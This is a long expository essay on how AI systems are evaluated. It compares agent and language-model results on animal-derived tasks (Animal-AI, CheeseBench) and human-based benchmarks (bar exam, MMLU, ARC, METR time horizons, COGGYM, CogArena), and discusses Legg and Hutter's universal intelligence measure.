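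Some claims are themselves about the mechanism. "Meerkats help their pups learn to handle scorpions" is about behaviour and its effects, while "meerkats intend their pups to learn" is also about what goes on in the adult's head. More successful lessons would support the first claim, but they would give little support to the second unless the experiment could distinguish intention from a response to begging calls.

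## AI systems in experiments designed for animals

Researchers adapted transitive inference tests from pigeons to language models by changing little more than the symbols. Experiments with mazes or hidden food are harder to adapt because the subject has to move around and see what happens, so researchers have rebuilt some of these as computer games. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes one such simulated laboratory, first released in 2019.

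### The Animal-AI arena

The subject in Animal-AI is a ball one unit across, in a fenced square arena 40 units wide. It sees only what is in front of it. At each step it can move forwards or backwards, turn 6° left or right, move and turn together, or do nothing. Green balls stand for food, and touching one ends the trial. Yellow balls add points without ending the trial. Red balls and red patches of floor deduct points and end the trial, while orange patches deduct points for as long as the subject stays on them.

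The score also falls by 1/t at every step, where t is the number of steps allowed, so an agent that wanders for the whole trial loses one point. Voudouris and colleagues compare this with withholding food from an animal before an experiment, which gives it a reason to hurry.

The test set has ten levels of 30 tasks, almost all adapted from animal experiments. Each task comes in three versions that differ in details such as the starting position, which makes 900 in all. In the 2019 competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, developers received the arena and its objects but not the tasks. They knew only that their agents would face problems that animals can solve. Most of the more than 60 entries were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The agent Trrrrr won, and ironbar came second.

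One task places a transparent wall between the subject and a green ball, which serves as food. The subject can see the ball but has to turn away from it to get round the wall. An agent might have learned only to turn until green is in the middle of its view and then go forward, which works well in an open arena but fails here. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, saw the agents Trrrrr and ironbar both run into the wall and keep pushing.

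Two other tasks used a Y-shaped fence. In one, the food was between the arms of the Y and the agent faced the point. In the other, the agent started between the arms and the food was at the point. Trrrrr did well on the first and very badly on the second. The researchers consider the swap in positions irrelevant to the ability being tested, and suspect that the agents were using shortcuts.

But the swap does matter to an agent that just pushes towards food. Pushing against a sloping fence from outside may slide the agent round to the opening, while pushing from inside drives it into a corner. The two tasks are therefore a good control for that strategy, and Trrrrr's results are what the strategy would produce.

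### Children in the same arena

The same team put 40 of the tasks online, four from each level, for children aged 6 to 10. Fifty-nine children finished them all. The researchers excluded children and agents that did badly on the four easiest tasks, which left 52 children and 30 of the competition's agents. The children averaged 0.61 out of 1 and the agents 0.34. The best agent on these tasks, ironbar, scored 0.49, which would have placed it at about the 22nd percentile of the children.

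The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen agent outscored a randomly chosen child, with ties counted as half. A figure of 50% would mean that neither group had an advantage.

| Level | What the subject has to do | Agent beats child |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach food in an open arena | 35% |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the better of several rewards | 43% |
| 3. Static obstacles | Get round or over walls, ramps and tunnels | 3% |
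| 4. Avoidance | Reach food without touching harmful areas | 17% |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Work out where unseen food must be, or knock it off a support | 13% |
| 6. Generalisation | Solve earlier kinds of task with new colours or shapes | 10% |
| 7. Internal modelling | Solve earlier kinds of task while the lights go on and off | 19% |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Find food that has moved out of sight | 5% |
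| 9. Numerosity and advanced preferences | Choose the larger number of rewards | 14% |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Use objects as tools to reach food | 25% |

The agents were not significantly worse than the children on the first two levels. They scored 25% on the last level, which is less impressive than it looks because the children also did badly there. Two tasks on that level involved using a large hook to drag a ball out of a red zone. Human infants can solve similar string-pulling problems at about 42 weeks, but these much older children did poorly on average. The game has no "pull" action, so a player had to turn away from the ball to push the hook, or reverse into it, and the hook was too big to see all at once.

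In one hidden-object task, a reward rolled out of a red zone and behind a barrier. The agent Ironbar passed, but the agent Trrrrr and the average child did not. A six-year-old surely knows that a ball behind a wall still exists, so the children's low scores probably came from the controls, the time limit or some other auxiliary factor. This makes an agent's failure on the same task also hard to interpret.

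Conditions also differed between the two groups. The children had twice as long for each task, because of differences in reaction times and how clearly they could see the arena. They watched a two-minute video, could repeat the practice rounds as often as they liked, and could learn from one task to the next. The agents received their exact speed as numbers, while the children had to read it from a display. These differences didn't all favor the same group, and they seem unlikely to explain gaps as large as the one in level 3.

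One agent's low score is weak evidence about the general method used to train it. Voudouris and colleagues later trained an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on one version of each of the 300 tasks. It would have come 61st out of 64 in the competition, one place below a program that acted at random. Trrrrr and ironbar took the top two places using customised versions of PPO and their own training programmes, without having seen any of the tasks.

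### Language models in the arena

In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same 40 tasks, with three attempts at each. The models received pictures of the arena and replied with short scripts. "Go(5)" moved the ball forward about five units, "Turn(-90)" turned it left, and "Think" let the model write out its reasoning. The prompt explained the goal and described the obstacles, including transparent walls.

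The models passed some tasks in the first two levels but few after that. They never did better than the ten best competition agents, and they did worse than the children at every level. Showing the models a worked example on the first three levels made no clear difference overall.

The models had much coarser controls than the children. A child could correct course at every step, but a model received no new observations until its script had finished, so if it turned 180°, it could miss food 90° to its right. Each model was also limited to 30 scripts per trial, which was a particular handicap when it had several balls to collect.

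Mecattaf and colleagues noticed that the models often lined up almost correctly with a ball and then just missed it. The instruction in their prompt not to turn by less than 25° may have contributed, since the arena allows turns of 6°. A model that is 12° off when a ball is 20 units away will pass about four units to one side of it (20 × sin 12° ≈ 4.2). To correct its aim by 12° while following the instruction, it would have to make two turns, such as 42° one way and 30° back.

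These results are reasonable evidence of how well three 2024 models handled this control scheme, but much weaker evidence that the models didn't understand physical objects. They don't show how a current model would perform.

### Nine rodent experiments in text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tested newer models on nine standard experiments designed for rats and mice. Each maze or chamber is a grid drawn in text characters, with # for a wall and an arrow for the model's position and direction. The model can go forward, turn left, turn right or stay still, and it sends up to eight actions at a time. By default it sees its last five observations and actions, and it can keep notes of up to 500 characters.

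Bugaud gives the model the same prompt in all nine tasks, telling it that it is in a behavioural experiment, that its only goal is to collect as much reward as possible, and that it should repeat whatever brings reward and change whatever doesn't. The model has to find out for itself what brings reward.

The table lists the tasks with the success rates Bugaud uses as rodent references.

| Task | What the animal learns | Rodent reference | Basis of the reference |
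|---|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | Where a hidden platform is | 85% | Length of the path to the platform |
| Barnes maze | Which hole leads to escape | 80% | Errors before finding the hole |
| Star maze | The route to the goal arm | 80% | Reaching the goal by the correct path |
| T-maze | Which of two arms holds the reward | 80% | Correct choice of arm |
| Radial arm maze | To collect food from four of eight arms | 70% | Trials with no memory errors |
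| Delayed non-match | To choose the option it was not shown | 80% | Performance on an easy version |
| Operant chamber | To press the correct lever | 90% | Lever presses after training |
| Shuttle box | To cross over before a shock | 70% | Shocks avoided by exercised rats |
| Place preference | Which chamber goes with reward | 75% | More than 55% of time in that chamber |

The rodent reference scores average 78.9%, and a program acting at random averaged 38.0%. The best of the six open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 68.0%. Among the seven closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 86.7%, or 78 successes in the 90 trials that counted. GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also beat the rodent average, with scores of 81% to 82%.

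Bugaud also tested a simple reinforcement learner with no language ability. It scored 98% in the operant chamber and 100% in the shuttle box, but 0% on the spatial mazes. An agent can therefore pass the two conditioning tasks using little more than Thorndike's principle, and the mazes are a better test of abilities beyond that.

### The radial maze and the shuttle box

Improvement was largest in the radial maze, where a subject has to keep track of which arms it has already visited. The best open-weight model succeeded 10% of the time. With the same interface, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 100%. GPT-4.1 scored 0%, but it mostly chose to stay where it was.

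Opus 4.7 succeeded in all ten of its trials. That is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 10% would almost never do this. Bugaud concludes that the open-weight models' failure did not reflect a basic limit of transformers. This conclusion seems right, and it doesn't depend on any comparison with rats.

It is less clear that Opus 4.7 remembers the arms as a rat does. The model can write in its notes that two arms are empty and read this before its next move, which a rat cannot do. Running the maze without notes, and with a history too short to cover the whole trial, would show how much the model relies on its notes. The game also has no explicit penalty for returning to an arm, while the rodent reference counts only trials without memory errors, so the two success rates may measure different things.

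In the shuttle box, a signal warns that a shock is coming, and the animal can avoid it by crossing to the other compartment. The closed models did surprisingly badly on this task. Most scored between 10% and 40%, and the best, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 60%, while the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 95%. This task probably accounts for at least half of Opus 4.7's 12 failures.

Bugaud suggests that the closed models may be more cautious about acting early, when the rewards are still unclear, and so learn too slowly for the 50 steps in each trial. Some models may also have scored well without using the signal, because a model that keeps crossing back and forth will avoid some shocks by luck, unlike one that waits to see what happens. Counting how often each model crosses when there is no signal would help separate these explanations.

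### Why 86.7% does not mean better than a rat

Opus 4.7 beat the rodent average by eight percentage points, or seven trials out of 90. No rodent took these tests, so Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published learning curves, which often used other measures. The water-maze experiments, for example, recorded how far mice swam, and Bugaud converted the distances into a success rate. The shuttle-box figure of 70% comes from rats on an exercise programme, and sedentary rats reached only about 53%. Bugaud calls these figures order-of-magnitude guides, so a lead this small is hard to interpret. The comparison is also unfair to the models in one respect, because the rodent figures describe animals after several training sessions.

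The scoring favours the models. Each one played every task in three views: a map of the whole maze, a map centred on the model's position, and a rough three-dimensional drawing. Only the best of the three results counted, which raises scores even if the view makes no difference. If a model succeeds 70% of the time in every view and has ten trials in each, the best of its three results will average about 82% by chance alone. Open-weight models typically had 50 trials per view, which would reduce the gain from about 12 points to about five. The scoring therefore also exaggerates the closed models' lead over them.

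According to Bugaud, using only the full map lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 points. That would put Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, which could be above or below the rodent average. The other three models that beat the average would fall below it.

The text version also changes what some tasks measure. In the original water maze, a mouse can't see the platform and has to learn its position from landmarks around the pool. In CheeseBench, the map shows the platform as a symbol. Bugaud wrote a program that finds the symbol and works out a route to it, and the program succeeded every time. A model could do the same without learning anything about landmarks. The star maze has a similar problem because the map marks a goal that was hidden in the original experiment.

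The interface also affects scores. When Bugaud changed one setting at a time, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score ranged from 20% when it could send up to 16 actions at once to 57% when its history contained only the latest observation and action. Some of this variation is probably noise, because three of the runs appear to have used the same default settings but scored 31.1%, 45.9% and 46.7%. In the main comparison, which used the default settings and more trials, the same model scored 68.0%. Bugaud therefore describes CheeseBench as a test of a model together with its interface, and these scores don't support a stronger claim.

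### Subjects that may have read about the experiment

A language model, unlike a rat, may well have been trained on the 1976 paper in which David Olton and Robert Samuelson described the radial maze, and perhaps on decades of later work explaining how the maze operates and what a successful animal does. CheeseBench does not state the goal of each task, but its prompt mentions a behavioural experiment, and an eight-armed maze is easy to recognise on a map. A model might therefore use a goal learned in training instead of discovering it from the rewards.

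Animal researchers have few methods for dealing with a subject's prior familiarity with an experiment. They can use animals that have never seen the apparatus, or change the pictures, as in the matching experiments with pigeons. With a language model, changing the symbols on the map might not help, because the model could still recognise the layout. Asking the model whether it recognises the experiment would not be conclusive either, since it might not report knowledge it was using.

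A better control would change the rule so that knowledge of the original experiment leads to the wrong answer. In the delayed non-match task, the subject normally earns a reward for choosing the option it was not shown. An experimenter could instead reward the option it was shown and compare how the model learns each rule. A model that relies on what it has read should start well on the usual rule and badly on the reversed one. If it then improves on the reversed rule, it is also learning from the rewards. Rats have untrained tendencies, such as alternating between the arms of a maze, so it would be useful to measure how quickly they learn both rules.

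Whether prior knowledge is a problem depends on the purpose of the test. If the goal is an AI agent that can find its way around a warehouse, prior knowledge of mazes is welcome. But a researcher comparing how models and rats learn from experience needs to know how much a model had learned before the experiment began.

Running 20 trials with one language model doesn't show how much individuals vary, as testing 20 rats would, because every trial tests the same subject. Mecattaf and colleagues left out error bars for their models for this reason. The lack of separate subjects matters less for claims about a particular model, because everyone who uses that version gets the same parameters, than for claims about language models in general. For those claims, 13 models from a few developers are a small and uneven sample.

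### Are language models too unlike animals?

A sceptic might say that language models are too unlike animals for such experiments to be useful. A hungry rat wants food, but the reward in CheeseBench is a number in the text, and the prompt has to tell the model to pursue it. The rat's brain changes as it learns, while the model's parameters stay fixed during the test. The model has no body and learned about space largely from human descriptions and pictures. On this view, a maze made of text characters tests how well a model reads diagrams and follows instructions.

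This is a good objection to comparing Opus 4.7's 86.7% with the rodents' 78.9%. It is a weaker objection to Rane and colleagues' proposal that AI evaluators borrow principles from animal research, because a control condition works whether or not the subject has a body or feels hunger. An evaluator can use controls to distinguish remembering a maze from learning it, as Pfungst did to distinguish face-reading from arithmetic.

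Rane and colleagues also recommend adapting a test to its subject, but this can remove what made the test informative. Drawing the platform on the map had this effect in the water maze. One remedy would be to leave the platform off the map until the model reaches it. The model would then have to use the landmarks to find it again from a different starting point, as a mouse does.

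## How tests based on human performance are built, and where they fail

Bugaud had to compare language models with rodents that never took the same tests. People can take the same tests as a model, which should make comparison easier, but evaluators use people as a reference in four ways, each with its own problems. They can give a model an exam written for people. They can give an AI test to a described group of people, whose score is called a human baseline. They can design a test around knowledge they assume every person has. Or they can measure how hard a task is by how long a person takes to do it.

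### A bar exam

For years, AI companies compared their models mainly by scores on standardised exams, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers.

Eric Martínez re-examined GPT-4's reported bar exam percentile in 2024 and found that it depended heavily on who the other test-takers were. The figure near 90 came from a comparison with a February sitting, which attracts many people who failed the previous July. Compared with July test-takers, GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile. Among people who passed, Martínez estimated that it was at about the 48th percentile overall and about the 15th on the essays.

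GPT-4 is long out of date, and a 2026 model would very probably score higher on the bar exam. But even a perfect score would not show that a model could do a lawyer's job. A law graduate who passes the bar can also remember what a client told her last week and notice when a case is beyond her. Examiners don't test these abilities because they can take most of them for granted in anyone who has finished law school, but they can't assume that a model has them.

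### What a score predicts

A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the general ability it is meant to measure. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell argues that most AI benchmarks lack construct validity because they predict real-world performance poorly.

The correlations that help an exam predict untested skills in people have been known since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that different mental tests share a general factor, g. In the simplest version of the idea, a person's score on a test is

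score = λ × g + whatever is specific to that test

where λ, the loading, is how strongly the test depends on g. If scores are standardised and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.7 would correlate at 0.49. Psychologists still dispute what causes the general factor, but the correlations themselves are well established.

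Language models' scores on different tests also correlate. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found strong evidence for a general factor, plus a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. Larger models tended to score higher on both. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, described the results better than one. The two studies used different tests and models, so they don't directly contradict each other. Many public models are modified copies of a few others, so the larger sample provides less evidence than 591 independent models would.

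Even a very strong general factor would not make a human exam valid for models. Suppose people who score 50, 60 and 70 on a law exam also score 50, 60 and 70 at advising clients, while models with the same exam scores get 10, 20 and 30 at advising. The two skills correlate perfectly in both groups, but a model that scores 70 on the exam is a much worse adviser than a person with the same score. A correlation shows that models better at one skill are also better at the other, but not how good they are at either.

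Before using the exam on models, an evaluator has to check what it predicts in models. Benchmark designers often do less than this. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with the help of 29 experts. Where designers defined what they were measuring, nearly half of the definitions were contested, and only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. The review covers what designers reported, so some of these benchmarks may be better than their papers suggest, though readers can't tell which ones from the papers alone.

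### Whose score is the human baseline?

Giving people and models the same test avoids some of this guesswork, but the evaluator still has to choose the people. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, crowd workers without special training got 34.5%, and the designers estimated that experts would get about 89.8%. A model that scored 60% was therefore well above human level by the first figure and well below it by the second. The designers based the expert figure on how strong candidates do on exams like those the questions came from, so it was not a measured baseline.

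Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025) used research on measurement to draw up a checklist for human baselines and applied it to 115 baselines in AI evaluations. They concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm claims about differences between people and models, including claims of "superhuman" performance.

Small samples are the easiest problem to see. Suppose 20 people average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 61% to 79%, so a model that scores 76% has not clearly beaten the human average. Testing more people would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't fix errors caused by testing the wrong people or by paying them per question, which gives them a reason to rush.

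### The knowledge that ARC assumes

People who already know a lot about a subject have an advantage in most tests. François Chollet designed ARC's grid puzzles to remove this advantage. Every puzzle requires some prior knowledge, so he based his on knowledge he thought everyone would have.

He took the list largely from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's work on "core knowledge". It includes the ideas that objects persist over time and affect each other when they touch, a sense of small numbers and of more and less, and simple geometry such as lines, symmetry and containment. Mitchell's essay notes that researchers disagree about whether people are born with these ideas or learn them early. ARC can work either way, as long as everyone who takes it has them.

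The assumption is much less safe for a model that receives each grid as digits. In a grid 30 squares wide, a square touches the one below it, but their digits are about 30 places apart in the text. A person sees a vertical line at once, while the model has to work out which digits form it. Yet the models that Mitchell discusses did far worse with images than with text.

In late 2024, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a set of 100 ARC puzzles, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. The score was an achievement in solving ARC puzzles, but weaker evidence that o3 had the core knowledge the puzzles assume. The ConceptARC study found that a model can reach the right grid through an unintended rule. A model might also understand a concept such as containment but fail a puzzle because it misreads the grid.

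Even so, ARC has an advantage over the bar exam, because Chollet listed what it assumes about the test taker. A critic can test whether a model has any item on that list. Nobody has a comparable list of everything the bar exam assumes about a law graduate.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, measures the difficulty of a task by how long people take to do it. Its researchers proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure that the organisation was using in mid-2026:

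1. Collect self-contained tasks with automatic scoring, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Pay skilled professionals to do them, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. Some tasks have no reliable times, and METR uses estimates for those.
3. Run the model six times on each task.
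4. Fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each length of task.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Suppose h is two hours and b is 0.7. The curve gives 80% for half-hour tasks, 67% for one-hour tasks, 33% for four-hour tasks and 20% for eight-hour tasks. A model with this curve therefore has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of half an hour.

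A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The two hours refer to how long people take, not how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. Tasks that take people about equally long can also differ greatly in difficulty for a model. GPT-5, from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

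The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes tasks harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take about two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period of fast growth on METR's chart may partly reflect models improving within that easier range.

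### Why the estimates broke down above 16 hours

Locating the 50% point requires tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026 METR was running short of tasks that models couldn't do, although it had just enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). For Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

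METR then tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. With so few long tasks, one success or failure can change the estimate substantially, and the curve beyond them is extrapolated from easier tasks. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

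Mistakes in the human times make this worse. If some four-hour tasks are recorded as 16 hours and some 16-hour tasks as four, the link between time and success looks weaker than it is, and the fitted curve is too flat. For a model that succeeds on most of the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too high. In March 2026, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%.

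Another correction goes in the opposite direction. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, so it can underestimate the length of a task that several professionals failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

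The rate of growth was much steadier, and the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the time between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change it, however. For example, METR might have had stronger professionals working on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

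This steadiness partly answers Witkin's objection, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR based its human times on a very small and biased sample of people. It does not answer Witkin's other complaint, that the tasks are unrealistic. They rarely penalise mistakes or involve interacting with other people. METR acknowledges these limits, and METR (2026) also reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its visual display than for software tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

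METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Longer tasks should help with the problem above 16 hours. Open-ended tasks are closer to real work, but when staff judge the results, the score also depends on how much the judges agree.

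### Responding like a person

All of these tests use people to judge how well a system performs. Psychologists have also begun to measure how closely a system's responses resemble people's, whether or not the responses are good. The resemblance matters to researchers who want to use models as simulated participants, or to keep AI agents out of online studies meant for people.

In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 258 experiments from 100 psychology papers into a common format and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Many of the questions have no right answer, such as how much blame each person deserves when several contributed to a bad outcome.

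The main measure is R², the squared correlation between people's average answers and a model's. It is 1 if the two have a perfect linear relationship and 0 if they have none. A model could have an R² of 1 while rating everyone 20 points more blameworthy than people did, so the researchers also measured how far apart the two distributions of answers were, on a scale where 0 means identical. For comparison, they split the human participants into random halves and measured how well the two halves' answers matched.

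| Material | Best model, R² | Human halves, R² | Best model, distance | Human halves, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Poor conversion of the experiments probably doesn't explain the gap. When 521 new people took 15 of the converted experiments, their average answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the human figure is based on group averages, in which individual quirks largely cancel out. One person's answers would probably match the group average less well. The results therefore show that these models are poor substitutes for a crowd of participants, but not that they are less typical than a single participant.

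A model might also differ from people because it reasons better than they do. Wu and colleagues doubt this because, in the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Eleven experiments are too few to show whether the model reasons better in the other 247. On questions about blame, it is also not clear what reasoning better would mean.

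*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates resemblance to people from ability more directly. AI agents take ten psychology experiments through a web browser, and the researchers check for "signatures", patterns that people reliably show in each experiment. They call a signature a capacity if doing the task well would also produce it, and a bias if it wouldn't.

For example, someone gathering rewards from one patch at a time should stay longer in each patch when the next one is harder to reach. People do stay longer, and they collect more reward as a result, so this behaviour is a capacity. In another experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with an opponent who copies its last move. People tend to answer a defection with a defection, but the policy that earns the most reward is to return to cooperating immediately. Retaliation is therefore a bias, and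 an agent that doesn't retaliate may play better than people.

Four inexpensive models took each experiment ten times. In sessions with enough data, they showed 66% of the bias signatures and 31% of the capacity signatures. They preferred to save more lives in every testable moral-dilemma session, but showed the effect of travel costs in none of the 32 testable foraging sessions. Much of their resemblance to people therefore came from patterns that good performance doesn't require. An agent could raise its score for resemblance by copying more human preferences, without getting better at the tasks.

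Finishing an experiment was not a sign of ability either. A program that pressed random keys finished every session, while the models passed all the completion checks in only 167 of 400 sessions. Most of the failures happened because a model declared the experiment over too early. Stopping early would be a serious fault in an agent at work, but it is weak evidence of how a model forages or remembers.

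No people have taken CogArena's own versions of the experiments, so its human figures come mainly from the original studies. CogArena also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, once on each experiment. It showed more of the human signatures overall than the four inexpensive models, but one run per experiment is too few to say how large the difference is.

### When a human standard is useful

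There is still a good case for human standards. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, criticise the assumption that researchers should measure models in human-like ways, but they want to add other kinds of test while keeping the human ones. A manager who hears that a model can usually do jobs that take a programmer half an hour has some idea what to give it. She learns much less from a score of 62% on an unfamiliar benchmark. The work was also designed for people. Contracts are in human language, and software has menus and buttons because people use it. A company deciding whether a model should replace or assist an employee has a reason to compare the two, so the comparison is not anthropocentrism.

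That reason applies best when the baseline is the people who would otherwise do the work. A hospital considering a model to read X-rays should compare the model with its own radiologists, on its own X-rays and with the equipment they normally use. It should also measure how well the radiologists do with the model's help, since it may use the model that way.

Human working time is useful for comparing models on well-specified software tasks, provided that the suite contains enough tasks that the models fail. The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon, but neither provides much evidence about work that is hard to score. ARC's assumptions about core knowledge are useful as hypotheses, which evaluators can test with the controls that animal researchers use.

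Exams borrowed from humans are the weakest of these tests. They show that a model can answer the questions, which is enough for helping students revise, but people usually infer professional skill from the scores, and that inference depends on facts about humans. To check whether it can also work for models, researchers could give many models the bar exam, have experienced lawyers grade the same models on real legal work without knowing their exam scores, and measure how well the scores predicted the grades. They would have to repeat the check as training methods changed, because a developer who trained a model heavily on bar questions could raise its exam score without improving its legal work.

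## Measures of intelligence that do not take humans as the standard

An exam score depends on which problems the examiner includes and how many marks each one carries. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to remove these human choices by including every problem a computer could pose. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reviewed definitions by psychologists and concluded that most describe an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that idea mathematically.

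### Every environment a computer could run

Legg and Hutter used the same framework as reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward. They used rewards because many subjects can't follow verbal instructions, which is also why trainers teach dogs with treats. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. The best policy with fair coins is to guess one head every time, but if the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

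The measure covers every environment that a computer program can describe, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself.

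The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. Legg and Hutter wanted agents to score higher, on average, for reasoning this way.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score on Legg and Hutter's measure, because it can play only one fairly complex game. A crude program that remembers which action has brought the best rewards after each observation scores higher. Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score. They thought some learning algorithms might do comparatively well, because the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

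*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because preferring simple explanations of our own world is not obviously a reason to care more about success in simple worlds.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score, to illustrate the practical side of the problem. AIXI starts with no specific knowledge of Earth, so nobody should want to ride in a car it is driving. Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but those environments don't matter to a passenger.

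### Changing the programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose there are only two environments, one that rewards an agent for pressing the same button every time and one that rewards it for alternating between two buttons. In a certain language, the shortest program for the first environment is 2 bits long and the shortest for the second is 5 bits. An agent that succeeds fully in the first environment and earns nothing in the second scores 2⁻² = 0.25, while an agent that does the opposite scores 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031.

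Another language might have a very short command for alternation, so that the descriptions take 5 bits and 2 bits instead. The second agent then scores 0.25 and the first 0.031, which reverses their order even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter argued that K is nearly independent of the language. A program can translate one language into another, so switching languages adds at most the length of the translator to K. An extra hundred bits hardly matter for a string with a K of a billion bits, but they matter much more here because the weight depends on 2⁻ᴷ. In the example, a change of three bits altered each weight by a factor of eight, and a hundred bits could alter a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

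*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that adding infinitely many environments does not average the problem away. Hutter was criticising a measure he had helped to create. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The chosen policy can be almost any policy that a computer can carry out. In a language that gives this environment most of the weight, that policy is very hard to beat. There is a language in which doing nothing scores as close to the maximum as we like, and another in which AIXI, built using a different language, scores close to zero while other agents score close to 1.

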